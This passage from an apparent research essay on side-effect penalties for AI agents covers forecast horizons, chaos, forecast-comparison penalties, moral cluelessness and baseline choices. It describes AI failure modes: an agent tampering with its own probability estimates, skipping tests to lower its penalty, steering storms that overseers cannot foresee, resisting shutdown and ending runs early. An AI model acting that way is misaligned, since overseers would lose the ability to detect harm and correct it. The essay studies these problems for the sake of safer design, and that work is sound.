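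| Initial error | Days to reach 100%, b = 0 | Days to reach 100%, b = 0.035% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1% | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| 0.01% | 26.6 | 19.6 |
| None | never | 19.9 |

Every tenfold improvement in the measurements would extend the useful forecast by 6.6 days if there were no b, but with b the added time shrinks towards zero. Even perfect measurements then give a useful forecast for only 20 days.

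The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. Zhang and colleagues estimate it at under 3 days for features smaller than 200 km, under 5 days for those smaller than 400 km and under 10 days for those smaller than 1,000 km. An agent that could change the weather would need a different horizon for a thunderstorm than for the storm system around it.

### What AI forecasting has changed

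ECMWF began issuing forecasts from a machine-learning system in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the new system's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based system out to 15 days, which gives up to one extra day of warning for rain. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) also reports a gain of up to a day for cyclones. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that is about as good overall as ECMWF's physics-based system for weeks two to six. It gains eight days in forecasting the clouds of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pulse of tropical rain that moves around the globe over several weeks.

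In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted an AI weather model's starting conditions to make its forecasts match the weather that had occurred. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and a smaller set of forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. The method requires data on the actual outcome, so it could not have produced these forecasts in advance. The same starting conditions reduced a second model's errors by at most 21%, so part of the improvement must have come from compensating for the first model's faults.

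Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give a reason to doubt that AI weather models can measure how far ahead the weather can be predicted. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very fast at first, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. AI weather models mostly lack this fast growth. They ran four versions of one well-known model, which move forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but small disturbances grew too slowly in it. The 1-hour version had much more realistic growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. They argue that coarse training data leave out small, fast motions, so a model learns the usual effect of those motions without their rapidly growing errors.

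A side-effect penalty depends on how far two worlds diverge after one small difference, and the model with the best forecasts may predict this divergence poorly. An agent using the 24-hour version would predict that a puff of smoke hardly changes next week's weather, while an agent using a physics-based model would predict that the change spreads.

The ensemble method of choosing a rollout length, which stops the rollout when the forecasts disagree, is also less reliable if the model underestimates how quickly forecasts diverge, because it would stop too late. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with four AI models that each produce a range of forecasts. The AI models struggled to reproduce the rapid early spread at small scales.

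Faults in the model can also matter more than faults in the measurements. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, ECMWF's ensemble predicted the landfall accurately, while an American ensemble predicted that the storm would head out to sea. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018) accept that small differences between models decided the forecast in this case. But they dispute the claim, made by a group of philosophers and statisticians, that even the slightest structural error undermines the probabilities from a nonlinear model. They find no mathematical result that supports a claim this general, and weather forecasters' experience is mostly against it. They conclude that one has to look at each model's record, which is a problem for an agent whose model has no record yet.

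### Audits of environmental forecasts

Environmental assessments resemble side-effect penalties more closely than weather forecasts do, because they predict what one project will change. Few people check these predictions afterwards. The best-known check is Buckley's (1991) *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*. *Who's assessing the assessments*, in Canadian Consulting Engineer, reports second-hand that Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate.

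*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, a British audit, examined 865 predictions for 28 projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. Of the 488 predictions that the auditors could check, 79% were accurate or nearly so. The accuracy rate for all 865 could be anywhere from 44%, if every unchecked prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right. Vague predictions are the hardest to check, so leaving them out could easily inflate the 79% figure.

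At the Olympic Dam mine in South Australia, ecologists monitored wildlife for ten years after the assessment. *A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component* reports that the assessment had confirmed or predicted over 95% of the bird, reptile and amphibian species they recorded, but was less successful for mammals. This is only weak evidence of how well side effects can be forecast, because predicting which animals live at a site is easier than predicting how a mine will affect them.

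A designer can't use the audits to estimate how fast forecasts lose accuracy, because the audits' percentages pool predictions for different dates and count a prediction about year 2 the same as one about year 20. The audits are still a reason to be cautious about shortening the horizon to fix bad forecasts. A substantial share of ordinary predictions failed even though experts made them about familiar kinds of project, so some of the error must be there from the start.

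### Forecasts decades ahead

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, compared forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions concerned things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run. Predictability tended to fall with time, but at different rates for different subjects. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders.

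Accuracy is easy to overrate when changes are rare. Suppose a border has a 1% chance of moving each year. Somebody who knows nothing about the region and always predicts no change will be right 95% of the time over 5 years, 90% over 10 and 78% over 25. Similarly, a forecast of no change scored 81.5 in Diplomacy. A side-effect penalty depends on the rare cases in which something does change, because those cases cause the harm. An agent that rounded a 5% chance of a leak down to zero would be right about 19 drums in 20. It would also bury every drum, even though the expected harm is 5 for burying a drum and 1 for the hot wash.

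There isn't much other evidence about forecasts of this length, for technology or for politics. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* criticizes writers on either side of the question for usually listing just a few striking successes or failures. A proper experiment would take at least ten years to give a result, so the review uses old forecasts. According to the review, many of these are too imprecise to score, and others concern quantities that are no longer measured. A designer who wants to know how well an agent can predict the social effects of its actions in 2046 therefore has almost no evidence to use.

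### Processes that stay predictable

Some things are much easier. If R(t) is the share of a radioactive material that remains after t years and T is its half-life, then

$$R(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so about 75% of a sample will be left after 10,000 years and 6% after 100,000. Nobody can predict when a single atom will decay, but a gram contains so many that the randomness averages out. A 1% error in the starting amount is still a 1% error 100,000 years later. An error in the half-life causes a forecast error that grows slowly. If the true half-life is 1% longer than the assumed one, the forecast is off by about 7% after ten half-lives, or 241,000 years.

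Many lasting side effects are hard to predict before they happen, but once they have happened, it is very certain that they will continue. It is hard to predict which species will die out and when, but once a species is extinct, we can be nearly as sure that it will still be missing in a thousand years as that it will be missing next year. Similarly, the credentials deleted in the test of coding agents would still have been missing a year later.

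Forecasts for the same place often lose accuracy at different rates, depending on the process being forecast. At Yucca Mountain, physicists can calculate how radioactive the waste will be in a million years. But uncertainty about everything else, including how radioactive material travels from failed containers to people's wells, widened the range of forecast doses a hundredfold.

Averages can also remain predictable after the details behind them no longer are. No one can predict whether it will rain at a given place on a day 200 days from now, but the agent can easily look up how often it rains there at that time of year. Suppose the drum's leak does harm only if it rains that day, which happens on 30% of such days. The expected harm of route B is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 100, or 15, and the agent can calculate this even if its weather forecast has no skill beyond two weeks.

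### One horizon for every effect

How a forecast's error grows matters as much as how long the forecast stays useful. A cutoff suits a forecast better than a discount does when the error starts small and doubles at a steady rate. For example, an initial error of 1% that doubles every two days is 8% on day 6 and 32% on day 10, and it reaches 100% soon after day 13. If a designer weighted each day by one minus the error, the weights would be 0.92 on day 6, 0.68 on day 10 and 0 on day 20. An exponential discount that also gave 0.68 on day 10 would give 0.79 on day 6, which is too low, and 0.46 on day 20, when the forecast is worthless.

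A discount suits a forecast that an outside event, such as a builder digging up the drum, is equally likely to overturn at any moment. Errors that build up at random, like those of the uncorrected pumps, grow with the square root of time, and a slowly widening margin of error describes them best. Forecasts about plutonium need hardly any adjustment for thousands of years. Whether an unreliable forecast should also be given less weight is a separate question.

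No single horizon fits all of these processes. If each step of the drum example is a day, a two-week cutoff would be reasonable for the weather, but it would remove the leak from the penalty even though rust is a slow process that engineers can study. A 200-day cutoff would include the leak, along with half a year of simulated weather and human decisions, most of them wrong. A single discount factor has the same problem. At γ = 0.9, day 14 has a weight of 0.23 and day 200 has almost none. At γ = 0.999, day 200 has a weight of 0.82, which also applies to the rain simulated for that day.

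A single horizon is defensible when everything the agent can affect changes in the same way, as in a gridworld with a 20-step run. Outside such closed environments, the evidence favours a separate horizon for each kind of effect, much as Canadian assessors set a boundary for each valued component. The designer should apply each horizon to when an effect starts, not to how long it lasts. An agent may be unable to predict whether a storm will bring down a weakened tree next month, but it can be confident that a fallen tree will stay down.

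## Whether unpredictable effects should count

Effects continue after they become unpredictable. A puff of smoke still changes the weather three weeks later, but nobody can predict how. Even if a designer gives each kind of effect its own time horizon, changes still occur beyond it, and the designer has to decide whether they count toward the penalty.

These changes can be large. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The help slightly changes when the two of them reach each later point on their way home, so they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything this child does is then a consequence of the help, and the number of people who owe their existence to it grows with each generation.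 Naiff and Goel reach the same conclusion about lifting a finger, through its effect on the weather.

### When every act has the maximum penalty

Suppose the penalty measures how much the actual world ends up differing from the baseline world, including its air molecules and people. After enough time, every act makes both completely different from the baseline, and so produces the maximum deviation.

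The penalty then can't guide the agent. Suppose a careful way of doing the task earns 5, a reckless way earns 6, and both incur the maximum deviation, which is 3 when multiplied by λ. The agent nets 2 by being careful and 3 by being reckless, so it chooses the reckless way. If λ is higher and the product is 7, the agent does nothing. No value of λ makes it choose the careful way. Lindner and colleagues raised this problem about long rollouts, and its more dangerous form is the one in which the agent is reckless.

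Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky in an online guide to AI alignment, adds that this failure could appear late. In training, an AI may have a simple model of the world in which most actions don't affect most things, so the penalty works as intended. Once it learns enough physics to see that every action affects everything, the penalty stops distinguishing between actions, perhaps when the AI is too capable for anyone to shut down.

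### Comparing forecasts instead of worlds

Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by comparing what one could have predicted. They sort possible worlds into cells using coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on every variable count as the same, wherever their atoms are. Write X for the event that somebody switched the AI on and ¬X for the event that nobody did. One version of their penalty is

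$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

where $V_w$ is the list of values that the variables take in world w. They want millions or billions of variables, so that an AI couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only needs to estimate the probabilities. The designer does have to leave out any variable that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use.

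Armstrong and Levinstein's main example is an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of this, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins. They don't think this should count as high impact, since all sorts of minor things could have swung an election that close. If the AI gives Alice a 50% chance with either breakfast, the two forecasts match and the penalty R is 0. If the AI knows the voter well enough to be certain of the result, the apricots raise Alice's chance from 0 to 100%, and R is at its maximum of 1. They count this dependence on what the AI can foresee as an advantage, because it helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

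Researchers disagree about a harder version of the case. Without the AI, the voter would have eaten apricots and voted for Alice. The voter would prefer biscuits, but the AI knows that serving them will elect Bob. Under the forecast comparison, the AI serves apricots and disappoints the voter. This stricter verdict seems safer than excusing the biscuits as a normal breakfast, because an AI with that excuse could tip thousands of close decisions through acts that look ordinary one at a time.

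The buried drum example needs only two variables, whether the grass is alive and whether the groundwater is clean. Without the agent, the grass is certain to be alive and the water is certain to be clean. Route A certainly kills the grass, so R is 1. Route B poisons the water with probability 0.5, so R is 0.5, and the agent buries the drum. R measures how much a probability changes and has no term for how bad the change is. If the designer weights the water by 100 and the grass by 1, the penalty is again 50 for Route B and 1 for Route A.

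Taking the maximum over cells causes another problem when there are many variables. A thousand variables with two equally likely values each make about 10³⁰¹ cells, all with tiny probabilities. Even a leak that was certain would change no cell's probability by more than 10⁻³⁰⁰. The formula would penalize an AI that forced the world into a few cells, which is what Armstrong and Levinstein fear most, but it would barely penalize ordinary harm. They mention that softer versions might work. A natural one is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences over all cells. It is 0 for identical forecasts and 1 for forecasts that don't overlap, and it would be 1 for the leak.

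### Blurred forecasts act as a discount

A penalty on the distance between forecasts discounts later effects even though nobody has chosen a discount factor. Suppose the agent's action raises some quantity by δ, and the forecast of that quantity follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ whether or not the agent acts. The total variation distance between the two forecasts is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 \;\approx\; 0.4\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

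where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and the approximation holds when δ is small compared with σ. For a shift of 1, the distance is 0.38 at σ = 1 and 0.04 at σ = 10. The shift is the same size in both cases, but a wider forecast hides more of it.

If errors build up at random, like those of the uncorrected pumps, σ grows with the square root of time. The distance then shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, which is a power of time and not an exponential:

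| Step | σ | Distance for a shift of 1 | Share of its value at step 1 | Same share with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.383 | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 5 | 0.080 | 21% | 79% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.040 | 10% | 37% |
| 400 | 20 | 0.020 | 5% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.004 | 1% | practically 0 |

Blurring reduces the penalty more than this discount does for about the first 280 steps, and much less after that. In a chaotic system, the distance for a fixed shift declines exponentially until forecast errors reach their maximum, then stays constant. If the errors double every two days, the distance halves every two days, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.71 per day.

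A penalty that counts only foreseeable effects can miss harm when the victims are unpredictable. Arbital raises the question of whether such a penalty would let an AI release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. For example, suppose about 8,100 people die in a normal year in a city of a million, with a standard deviation of 90. A poison that kills nine more people at random shifts the forecast by a tenth of a standard deviation, so the distance between the forecasts with and without the poison is 0.04. If the designer lists every resident as a separate variable, each one's chance of dying rises by nine in a million. Both measures are close to zero, even though the agent knows that it will kill nine people.

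Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures handles this case better. It uses a large collection of utility functions, each scoring outcomes by something that people might care about, and calculates how much each function's expected score changes when the AI is on. The expected score of a function that counts deaths changes by nine, however much the yearly total varies and whoever the victims are. An effect that is equally likely to raise or lower a score by the same amount still contributes nothing, because its average is zero. The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose the functions, which need to cover nearly everything that matters to people.

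### Ice ages and aimed hurricanes

Yudkowsky's other objection is that chaos could leave an AI free to steer the weather. If any act will change the atmosphere anyway, the AI has no reason not to change it in ways that help its task, such as by causing a hurricane or a lightning strike. Alignment researchers have since turned this problem into test cases.

In one example, an AI has to cool a data centre. It can do so in the normal way or by starting an ice age, which cools the building more efficiently and displaces the air molecules just as much. Suppose the outside temperature varies around the seasonal average with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and an ice age lowers that average by 6 degrees. Once the weather in the actual world has diverged from the weather in the baseline world, the two temperatures are independent draws.

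| What the penalty measures | Normal cooling | Ice age |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two worlds' temperatures | 5.6 degrees | 7.6 degrees |
| Gap between the two average temperatures | 0 degrees | 6 degrees |
| Distance between the two forecasts | 0 | 0.45 |

The method in the first row takes the gap between each possible pair of worlds and then averages the gaps, so it penalizes the AI for weather it has only reshuffled. Most of the penalty for an ice age is then a fixed amount that applies to any action at all. The methods in the other two rows average or forecast before comparing, and both give the two plans clearly different penalties. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal relies mainly on this order of operations.

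In the other test, the AI protects the data centre from a warming climate by sending hurricanes at industrial countries until they can no longer emit greenhouse gases. The number of hurricanes in the world doesn't change, so a penalty whose only storm variable is the yearly total would miss this. If the variables record where storms land, the penalty can detect it. When each of fifty coasts normally has a 2% chance of being hit by the next storm, aiming that storm at one coast raises that coast's chance to 100%, a distance of 0.98. The variables have to be coarse enough to leave out individual air molecules and fine enough to record which country a storm destroys, so choosing them takes some knowledge of what people value.

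In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) steered a simulated hurricane. They started from the observed weather two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Nova Scotia in 2022, and used a weather model with learned components that let them calculate how each change in the starting conditions alters the result. Over 1,000 rounds, they adjusted those conditions to produce a storm where Hurricane Sandy had come ashore in 2012, while penalizing large adjustments. The unaltered simulation ended with a central pressure of 976 hectopascals near Nova Scotia. The altered storm turned west to the American coast and its pressure reached 919, well below Sandy's 940 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The same method worked on four other hurricanes.

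None of the 1,000 simulations with random changes of about the same average size came close to this result. This gives 95% confidence that a random change produces such a storm less than 0.3% of the time. A penalty on actual differences treats the random and calculated changes alike, because both rearrange the whole atmosphere. A penalty based on comparing forecasts is almost zero for the random change and nearly the maximum for the calculated one, as long as the forecast includes the calculation.

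The experiment doesn't mean that an AI could do this in the real atmosphere. Hakim and Agrawal changed temperatures and pressures over a wide area, and most of the effect came from a trough in the jet stream, not from the hurricane. The altered trough was about as cold as any that weather balloons have recorded nearby at that time of year. Their model is also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) cautions that small perturbations exploiting chaos cannot be found robustly, even in experiments that assume a perfect model. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes diverting extreme weather with small, well-timed nudges, but says that searching for the best nudge in a full model of the atmosphere is computationally impractical. Even so, Japan has a research programme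 that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

Counting unpredictable effects can also give an AI a reason to suppress chaos. Arbital describes an AI that expects several tasks and uses the first to build a weather-control system, so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. This plan would benefit the AI under a penalty on actual differences. If the penalty instead compares forecasts with those for a world in which the AI was never on, a permanently calm atmosphere is an enormous and predictable change, so the plan looks much worse.

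### What philosophers say about unknowable consequences

Moral philosophers faced this problem long before anyone proposed a side-effect penalty. If whether an act is right depends on its consequences, and most of those consequences are unknowable, it seems that nobody can tell which acts are right.

An old reply is that effects fade. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that an action's effects eventually become small changes spread over a wide area, too slight to outweigh an obvious difference in the immediate results. J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences in 1973 to "the furthermost ripples on a pond". Greaves rejects this reply because an action can change which children are born. A different person living a different life is a large effect, and the number of such people grows with each generation.

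Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue that the large effects cancel only partly, leaving a remainder that tends to grow with the number of effects. If each effect is equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, the total after n effects is typically about 0.8√n away from zero, which is 8 after a hundred effects and 80 after ten thousand. The chance that helping the old lady turns out better than walking on is therefore close to one half.

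Greaves's solution is to compare the acts by expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but walking past her might do so just as plausibly. If the two possibilities deserve equal probability, they cancel out, and only foreseeable effects distinguish the acts. An expected-harm penalty treats the agent's puff of smoke the same way. It needs no discount or cutoff to remove butterfly effects, because they average to zero.

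James Lenman objected in 2000 that this relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour either possibility. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. If somebody draws a book from an unseen shelf, its cover is either red or not red, which suggests a probability of one half for red. It is also one of perhaps ten colours, which suggests one tenth. Greaves concedes this but thinks some restricted form of the principle must be right, since even the analysis of medical trials depends on one. The two stories about the dictator match in every detail, so there is no competing way to divide up the possibilities. This reply seems strong enough to cover unpredictable effects on air molecules.

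The argument that unpredictable effects cancel out doesn't extend to what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a charity that distributes bednets against malaria saves children's lives, which probably affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These effects aren't symmetrical, so they don't automatically cancel. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

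One response is to let an agent keep a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose that the evidence about the drum supports any chance of a leak from 0.5% to 50%. The expected harm of route B is then between 0.5 and 50, against 1 for route A, so which route is better depends on which forecast in the set is used. Greaves considers several rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every forecast, so it permits both routes and the agent may still bury the drum. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any forecast, which leaves the agent with no route it may take. To get a decision that protects against the leak, a designer has to add something to these rules, such as the caution of a tightening tolerance, which would favor route A.

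### How fast predictable influence fades

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, replaces the image of ripples with a model. The paper asks whether people today can improve the far future on purpose, but the arithmetic also applies to a lasting change that somebody causes by accident. An action makes some state of the world more likely by an amount p. The difference lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which the world would be in the same state either way. If such events occur at a constant rate r and the state matters by v(t) per year at time t, the expected value is

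$$p\int_0^{T} v(t)\,e^{-rt}\,dt$$

where T is the date after which nothing can make a difference any more. If the agent has poisoned a well, a nullifying event could be a clean-up, but it could also be a factory that would have poisoned the same well anyway. The second kind is easy to forget. It makes the agent's contribution fade even though the water never gets better.

The rate r is a constant hazard, so it discounts later effects exponentially, whereas a forecast whose errors build up at random loses accuracy more slowly. With v fixed at 1 and T very distant, the integral is 1/r, which is 100 for a rate of 1% a year and 1,000 for 0.1%. In Tarsney's main model, humanity can settle other stars, so the value at stake eventually grows with the cube of time. With v equal to t³, the integral is 6/r⁴, and the same tenfold drop in r multiplies it by 10,000. The answer then depends almost entirely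 on r, which Tarsney calls the hardest parameter to estimate.

Tarsney concludes that the far future dominates if one is willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, but that on some plausible views of the facts it dominates only because of those probabilities. For side effects, the model is most useful as a reminder that predictability and importance are separate. Tarsney remarks that somebody who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly sure it will still be there in a million years. This fails as a way to influence the far future only because the object doesn't matter, whereas a buried drum of solvent would.

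### Whose forecast the penalty uses

If only predictable effects count, the penalty depends on who makes the prediction. Tarsney wants people to act on the probabilities that their evidence supports, given their own ability to draw conclusions from it. By that standard, a better forecaster is responsible for more. The designer of a penalty can choose among several forecasters, and they disagree most about deliberate steering:

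| Forecaster | Random puff of smoke | Calculated change that steers a storm | Poison with nine unknown victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal observer who knows every fact | Very large | Very large | 9 deaths |
| The agent | 0 | Very large | 9 deaths |
| Overseers who can't repeat the calculation | 0 | 0 | 9 deaths, if they recognise the poison |

Judging predictability by what an ideal observer could foresee brings back the original problem, because someone who could follow every molecule would foresee a different storm after every act. Judging it by the overseers' forecast leaves out too much. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may know about long-term effects that its overseers can't foresee. The overseers would mistake a storm that the agent steered for ordinary bad luck. The same problem arises if the designer gives the penalty a deliberately weak model to keep butterfly effects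 out. The agent would plan with its good model and use exactly those effects that the weak one can't predict.

That leaves the agent's own forecast, which the agent can tamper with. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI could rewrite the part of itself that estimates probabilities, since that part calculates its penalty. They note the counterargument that an AI committed to low impact would want its later versions to stay committed, but they don't find it fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to tamper is even stronger here than with a reward signal, and they found hardly any research on the problem. Using one model for both the task and the penalty would help, because an agent that made itself unable to predict storms could no longer aim them. But the agent could still make itself unable to predict changes in things that don't affect its task, such as the groundwater.

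### Whether an agent gains by not looking

An agent can stay ignorant without damaging its model, simply by not investigating. Suppose that treating a lake earns a reward of 5, that the treatment is equally likely to raise or lower the fish stock by 40, and that a free test would reveal which. If λ is 1 and the penalty is the size of the expected change, an agent that skips the test expects no change on average, so it treats the lake and nets 5. If it ran the test, it would face a penalty of 40 whatever the result, so it would leave the lake alone and get nothing. The agent therefore skips the test and treats the lake, which lowers the fish stock by 40 half the time.

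This is a general feature of such penalties. Let D be the change an act causes and I the information from a test. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[D]\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\big|\mathbb{E}[D \mid I]\big|\,\big]$$

Learning more can raise the average penalty for a given act but never lower it. The drum, however, can only do harm, so an X-ray leaves the average penalty for burying it at 50 and lets the agent avoid the bad cases.

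The penalty could instead count only losses, and count them before averaging. The untested treatment then has a penalty of 20, so the agent wouldn't risk it. With the test, the agent treats the lake when the result is good and expects 2.5, which makes testing worthwhile. But this rule also penalizes butterfly effects. Every act moves some storm towards somebody, and if the storms it moves away don't offset this, every act has a large penalty again.

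The difference between the fish and the storms is that a test can settle the question about the fish. A designer could therefore let gains offset losses only where no reasonable test would tell them apart. Write L for the loss, with gains counted as negative, and let I be what a reasonable set of tests would reveal, whether or not the agent runs them:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mathbb{E}[L \mid I],\, 0)\big]$$

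Under this rule, the untested treatment has a penalty of 20. The puff of smoke has no penalty, because no test would show whom the storms it causes will hit. The agent can no longer lower its penalty by failing to learn what it could easily have found out.

Someone then has to decide which tests are reasonable. American agencies face a similar question when they decide how much new research an environmental review needs. What counts as reasonable changes as forecasting takes less computing power. Hakim and Agrawal ran their search for a second Sandy on a single graphics processor, so some tests for effects on storms that would have been unreasonable in 2015 might be reasonable now.

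## When the penalty is charged and whether plans stay consistent

After choosing which effects to penalize, a designer must decide when the agent receives the penalty. The agent can receive the whole penalty when it acts, based on a forecast of the effect, or a smaller penalty at every step while the effect lasts. Either can deter the agent from acting. Once it has acted, the agent can stop the per-step penalty by repairing the damage, but it can't reduce a penalty it has already received.

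### The open door, state by state

The open-door example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues shows the difference most clearly. The agent has to leave the house to go to the shop, and the wind breaks the vase unless the agent closes the door behind it.

Let a broken vase count as a deviation of 1, and let λ be 1. With the stepwise inaction baseline and a rollout, the agent receives a penalty of 1 as soon as it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout where the door is open and survives in the one where the agent stays inside. The agent then has to choose what to do outside:

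| Choice outside | Vase afterwards | Vase if the agent does nothing | Penalty if only losses count | Penalty if gains count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | broken | broken | 0 | 0 |
| Close the door | whole | broken | 0 | 1 |

Relative reachability counts only losses, so the agent would gain nothing by closing the door and would be delayed. AUP also counts gains, so it could penalize the agent again for saving the vase. In both cases, the agent has already been penalized for the vase, so it leaves the door open even though it could still save the vase.

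The inaction baseline compares the actual world with one where the agent never left the house. The agent receives no penalty if the vase survives and a penalty of 1 at every step from the moment it breaks, so the agent now has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend this baseline for delayed effects, although none of the gridworlds they tested contains a case like the door.

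*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post by Krakovna, gives a more serious example. An agent has to drive along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian further ahead. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving by default. If the agent then does nothing, the car hits the pedestrian, so the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to brake. One reader suggested comparing the result with the present, when the pedestrian is still alive. Turner replied that this would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, since it is currently on and able to stay on.

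A third test case shows that the penalty can depend on the order in which an agent builds the parts of the same plant. The agent is building a nuclear power plant that will soon start running and will release dangerous radiation unless the agent adds safety features. Suppose the release counts as 1,000. If the agent builds the safety features first, no rollout contains a release and it receives no penalty for one. If it builds the reactor first, it receives the full 1,000 when the reactor becomes able to run, even if it plans to add the safety features next. After that, the penalty gives it no reason to add them.

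Penalizing the dangerous order makes some sense, since somebody might switch the agent off halfway through. But some tasks have no safe order. An agent may also discover the danger only after it has built the reactor, when it most needs a reason to act.

The oldest baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, does well on the door because the vase was whole at the start. In the 2018 experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, every penalty with this baseline also left the rescued vase alone. But relative reachability and AUP then made the agent take the customer's sushi off the belt. So each of the three baselines fails one test:

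| Baseline | Closes the door | Leaves the rescued vase alone | Leaves the sushi alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | yes | yes | no |
| Inaction from the start | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise inaction with a rollout | no | yes | yes |

### Keeping the good kind of offsetting

The inaction baseline fails on the rescued vase because it rewards every kind of offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues suggest correcting this by changing the task reward so that the agent is rewarded for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of once for taking it off the belt.

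This works only if the reward is large enough. In the earlier run of 20 steps, the vase would have broken at step 5, and the agent can put it back so that it breaks at step 8. With a reward of 1 per step, an agent that leaves the vase alone collects 20 and receives penalties of 16, for a net 4. An agent that puts it back collects 7 and receives penalties of 3, also for a net 4. With a reward of 2 per step, the net totals are 24 and 11, so the agent leaves the vase alone. The reward per step must therefore exceed the penalty per step.

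Another option in Vika's post is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. When the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, the new baseline starts with the vase off the belt, so putting it back would count as damage. The agent on its way to the shop has earned nothing yet, so its baseline still starts in the house and it closes the door. This works for both examples, but it wouldn't work for the buried drum. Once the agent has collected its reward for cleaning the machine, the new baseline world contains the drum. The leak at step 200 then occurs in both worlds, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

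A third possibility is to charge a single penalty at the start of the run, comparing the agent's whole plan with doing nothing. This penalty accounts for closing the door and for the power plant's safety features, whatever the order of work. A reader objected that such a penalty depends on everything the agent will ever do, whereas standard learning algorithms need one that depends on the current state and action. Vika replied that one could draw a random number of steps, simulate the plan and inaction for that long, and compare the results. This requires a model that can predict the effects of any action, while an inaction rollout only requires predicting what happens when the agent does nothing.

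The discussion of *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* includes a compromise in which an effect counts if it appears in a simulation where the agent stops after its latest action, doesn't appear in one where it stops just before that action, and occurs under the full plan. Each effect the agent directly causes then counts exactly once. If the agent plans to close the door, the vase doesn't break under the full plan, so the agent receives no penalty for a broken vase. But if a rescue counts as an effect, the agent could also avoid most of the penalty for the rescue by planning to put the vase back.

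Naiff and Goel worry mainly about the agent reversing old changes, so they would accept offsetting only over short periods. If the baseline restarted every 100 steps, the agent would close the door on its way out but would not tear down a footbridge it built five years ago.

However, elapsed time is only a rough guide to whether people have come to rely on a change. For example, nobody relies on a buried drum of solvent, and if the agent could dig it up at step 150 for a harm of 5, it would prevent an expected harm of 50. But a baseline that restarted at step 100 would already include the drum and its leak, so the agent would leave the drum in the ground.

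### Penalties and the end of a run

*IncentRL* (2026) notes that an agent that receives a constant penalty until the run ends may prefer to end the run earlier. If the agent broke a vase at step 10 and receives a penalty of 1 per step from then on, ending the run at step 20 instead of step 100 avoids 80 in penalties, which gives it a reason to hurry that is unrelated to the task.

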